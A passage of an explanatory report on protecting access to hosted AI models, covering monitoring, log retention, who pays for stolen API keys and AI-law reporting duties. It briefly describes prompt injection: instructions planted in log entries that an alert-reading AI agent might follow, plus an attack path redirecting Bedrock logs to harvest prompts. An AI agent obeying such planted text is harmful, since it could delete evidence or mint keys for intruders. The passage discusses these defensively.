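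OWASP acknowledges that monitoring depends on complete logs and on people or software connecting the right entries. It also warns about false alarms, which can be numerous even when a rule is accurate. If a rule wrongly flagged one in 1,000 honest conversations and the retailer had 10,000 a day, it would receive ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If someone steals a key once a year, the employee who reads the alerts will probably have stopped paying attention before the theft. Requiring two independent signals, as FortiGuard suggests, considerably reduces the number of false alarms.

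Some companies use AI agents to read alerts faster than people can. OWASP considers this reasonable if people supervise the agents, but points out that attackers can target the agents too. An intruder could plant instructions in a log entry that an agent will read, so the agents should not have permission to delete logs or create keys.

### Conversations as evidence

The text of conversations is useful evidence, but it is also the most private part of a log. The retailer may need it to find out whether an intruder obtained a customer's address through the chatbot, or which planted sentence misled an agent. But keeping it means storing thousands of customers' complaints, including details that some customers would not want an employee to read.

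People also put passwords and keys into prompts. The detection.fyi rule *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* searches conversations for them. Under the rule, any match is a reason to replace the credential, because the prompt may have been copied into logs. The rule can work only if the company records conversations, which itself creates this risk.

XM Cyber warns that an intruder who can change where Bedrock sends its logs could quietly collect customers' prompts, according to VPN Central's *Researchers outline eight AWS Bedrock attack paths*. The retailer should therefore send its logs to a separate account, where the gateway can add entries but not read or delete them.

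The retailer could detect most theft of computing without the content of conversations. The time, identity, network address, region, model and number of tokens would reveal four of the five signals in the first table, and the separate record of changes to settings would reveal the fifth, disabled logging. The retailer could keep these details for a year and conversations for 30 days, or longer if they are part of an investigation. At 1,000 conversations a day, it would hold about 30,000 at any time, instead of the 365,000 it would hold if it kept them all for a year.

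Under this compromise, though, if the retailer discovers in June that an intruder was in its systems in March, the conversations from March will be gone. It may then have to warn every customer who used the chatbot that month, because it can't tell whose data the intruder saw. A hospital might therefore keep conversations longer, with stricter rules on who can read them.

Storing a hash, a short code calculated from a text, is less intrusive than storing the text itself. OWASP suggests storing hashes or summaries of the details that agents send to tools. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a known text appeared in a request, but generally can't use it to read an unknown text. Hashes would help the retailer find other conversations with the same planted sentence, as long as the wording was identical.

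### Who is in a position to act?

Up to four organisations may share responsibility for one chatbot. The model provider develops the model, and a cloud host may run it. A software firm may build the application. The customer, here the retailer, owns the account and pays the bill.

Under AWS's "shared responsibility" model, as *Detect Amazon Bedrock Misconfigurations with Datadog Cloud Security* (2025) summarises it, AWS secures the infrastructure, and customers are responsible for configuring Bedrock safely and controlling who has access. The retailer is therefore responsible for a key left in its web page.

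| Organisation | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Patterns across many customers, if it also runs the model | Ban accounts, strengthen safeguards, offer hard spending caps |
| Cloud host | Every identity, request and charge in the account | Restrict leaked keys, warn customers, set safe defaults |
| Application builder | What users ask and which tools the application calls | Identify users, limit them, fix flaws |
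| Customer | Whether activity matches its business | Cancel keys, set limits, dismiss contractors |

None of them can see every sign of misuse. A provider may notice thousands of accounts sending similar requests, but only the retailer knows that it has no employees in the country where a request came from. The choice of host also affects what the provider can see. According to the same summary, Bedrock does not share customers' prompts and answers with the companies that developed the models. This protects privacy, but it also prevents those companies from spotting suspicious prompts.

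The application builder and the retailer often have different incentives. If the builder puts a key in the chat window to save a day's work, the retailer pays if someone steals it. Their contract should say who stores the key, who receives alerts at night, how quickly each side must tell the other about a leak, and who pays if the builder caused it. OWASP similarly advises providers to clearly tell the company deploying the model if it is responsible for monitoring.

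### Who pays the bill?

Unit 42 says that victims of such a theft have "very little recourse" to recover what they owe an AI service, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company. The usual contracts support this view. AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused the problem by breaching the agreement. OpenAI's terms also make account holders responsible for all activity under theirs.

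Under US federal law, a consumer whose credit card is stolen generally owes at most $50, so the bank has a strong reason to detect fraud. A company whose API key is stolen has no comparable protection. The provider can charge it for all of the thief's requests and therefore has less reason to stop them.

The case for making customers pay is that they choose where to store their keys and whether to set limits. If providers refunded every theft, some customers would be careless, and a dishonest one could use a model heavily and then claim that a thief had done it.

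This argument is weaker when the provider contributed to the loss. Google told developers that their Maps keys were safe to publish and later let the same keys call Gemini. A developer who followed that advice could hardly have prevented the theft. Providers also decide whether an account has a hard cap by default and how quickly that cap takes effect. A refund also probably costs a provider less than the billed amount, since the list price of inference includes more than the cost of running the hardware.

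A provider may waive some charges out of goodwill, but no large provider appears to publish how often it does so or how it decides. A victim is more likely to get a waiver if it reports the theft promptly, has cancelled the credential and can show from its logs which requests were not its own. The retailer should still plan on paying the full amount. It can ask for better terms when it signs a large contract, or check whether its cyber insurance covers unauthorised use of computing as well as stolen data.

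### What the law requires

New AI laws cover the protection of model weights more than the protection of access to a running model. Most of the relevant duties apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Access security | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
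| EU code of practice | Providers of those models that sign its safety chapter | Mostly protection of unreleased weights | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The largest must publish how they secure unreleased weights | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework | Within 72 hours |

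The duty in Article 55 of the AI Act is the broadest of these because it covers the model as a whole, which could include the service people use to reach it. It applies to providers of models with systemic risk, and a model is presumed to have systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A retailer that rents such a model is not its provider, so the duty doesn't apply to the retailer.

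The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its detailed security measures focus on preventing the theft of unreleased model weights. It also gives limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure, and Anthropic and OpenAI now run similar programmes. The code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

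SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly. Unauthorised access counts if it involves the weights and results in death or injury. Other reportable incidents include catastrophic harm caused by a model and a loss of control that injures someone. In the Mythos Preview incident, outsiders reportedly used the running model to build simple websites. Even if that is accurate, the incident would probably not have been reportable. New York's law closely follows California's but has a shorter reporting deadline.

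The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires them to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, and Article 12 requires them to record events automatically. The Act's minimum retention period for these logs is six months, although OWASP says Article 12 calls for several years. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so companies should check which dates apply to them.

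A chatbot that answers questions about parcels isn't a high-risk system. For a retailer with customers in the EU, the most relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires security appropriate to the risk for any system that handles personal data. If an intruder reads customers' conversations, the retailer must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high.

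None of these laws requires the retailer to report the theft of its key if the thief only used it to run a model and saw no personal data. If the retailer pays the bill and says nothing, the theft won't appear in any public count, which is one reason nobody knows how common such thefts are.
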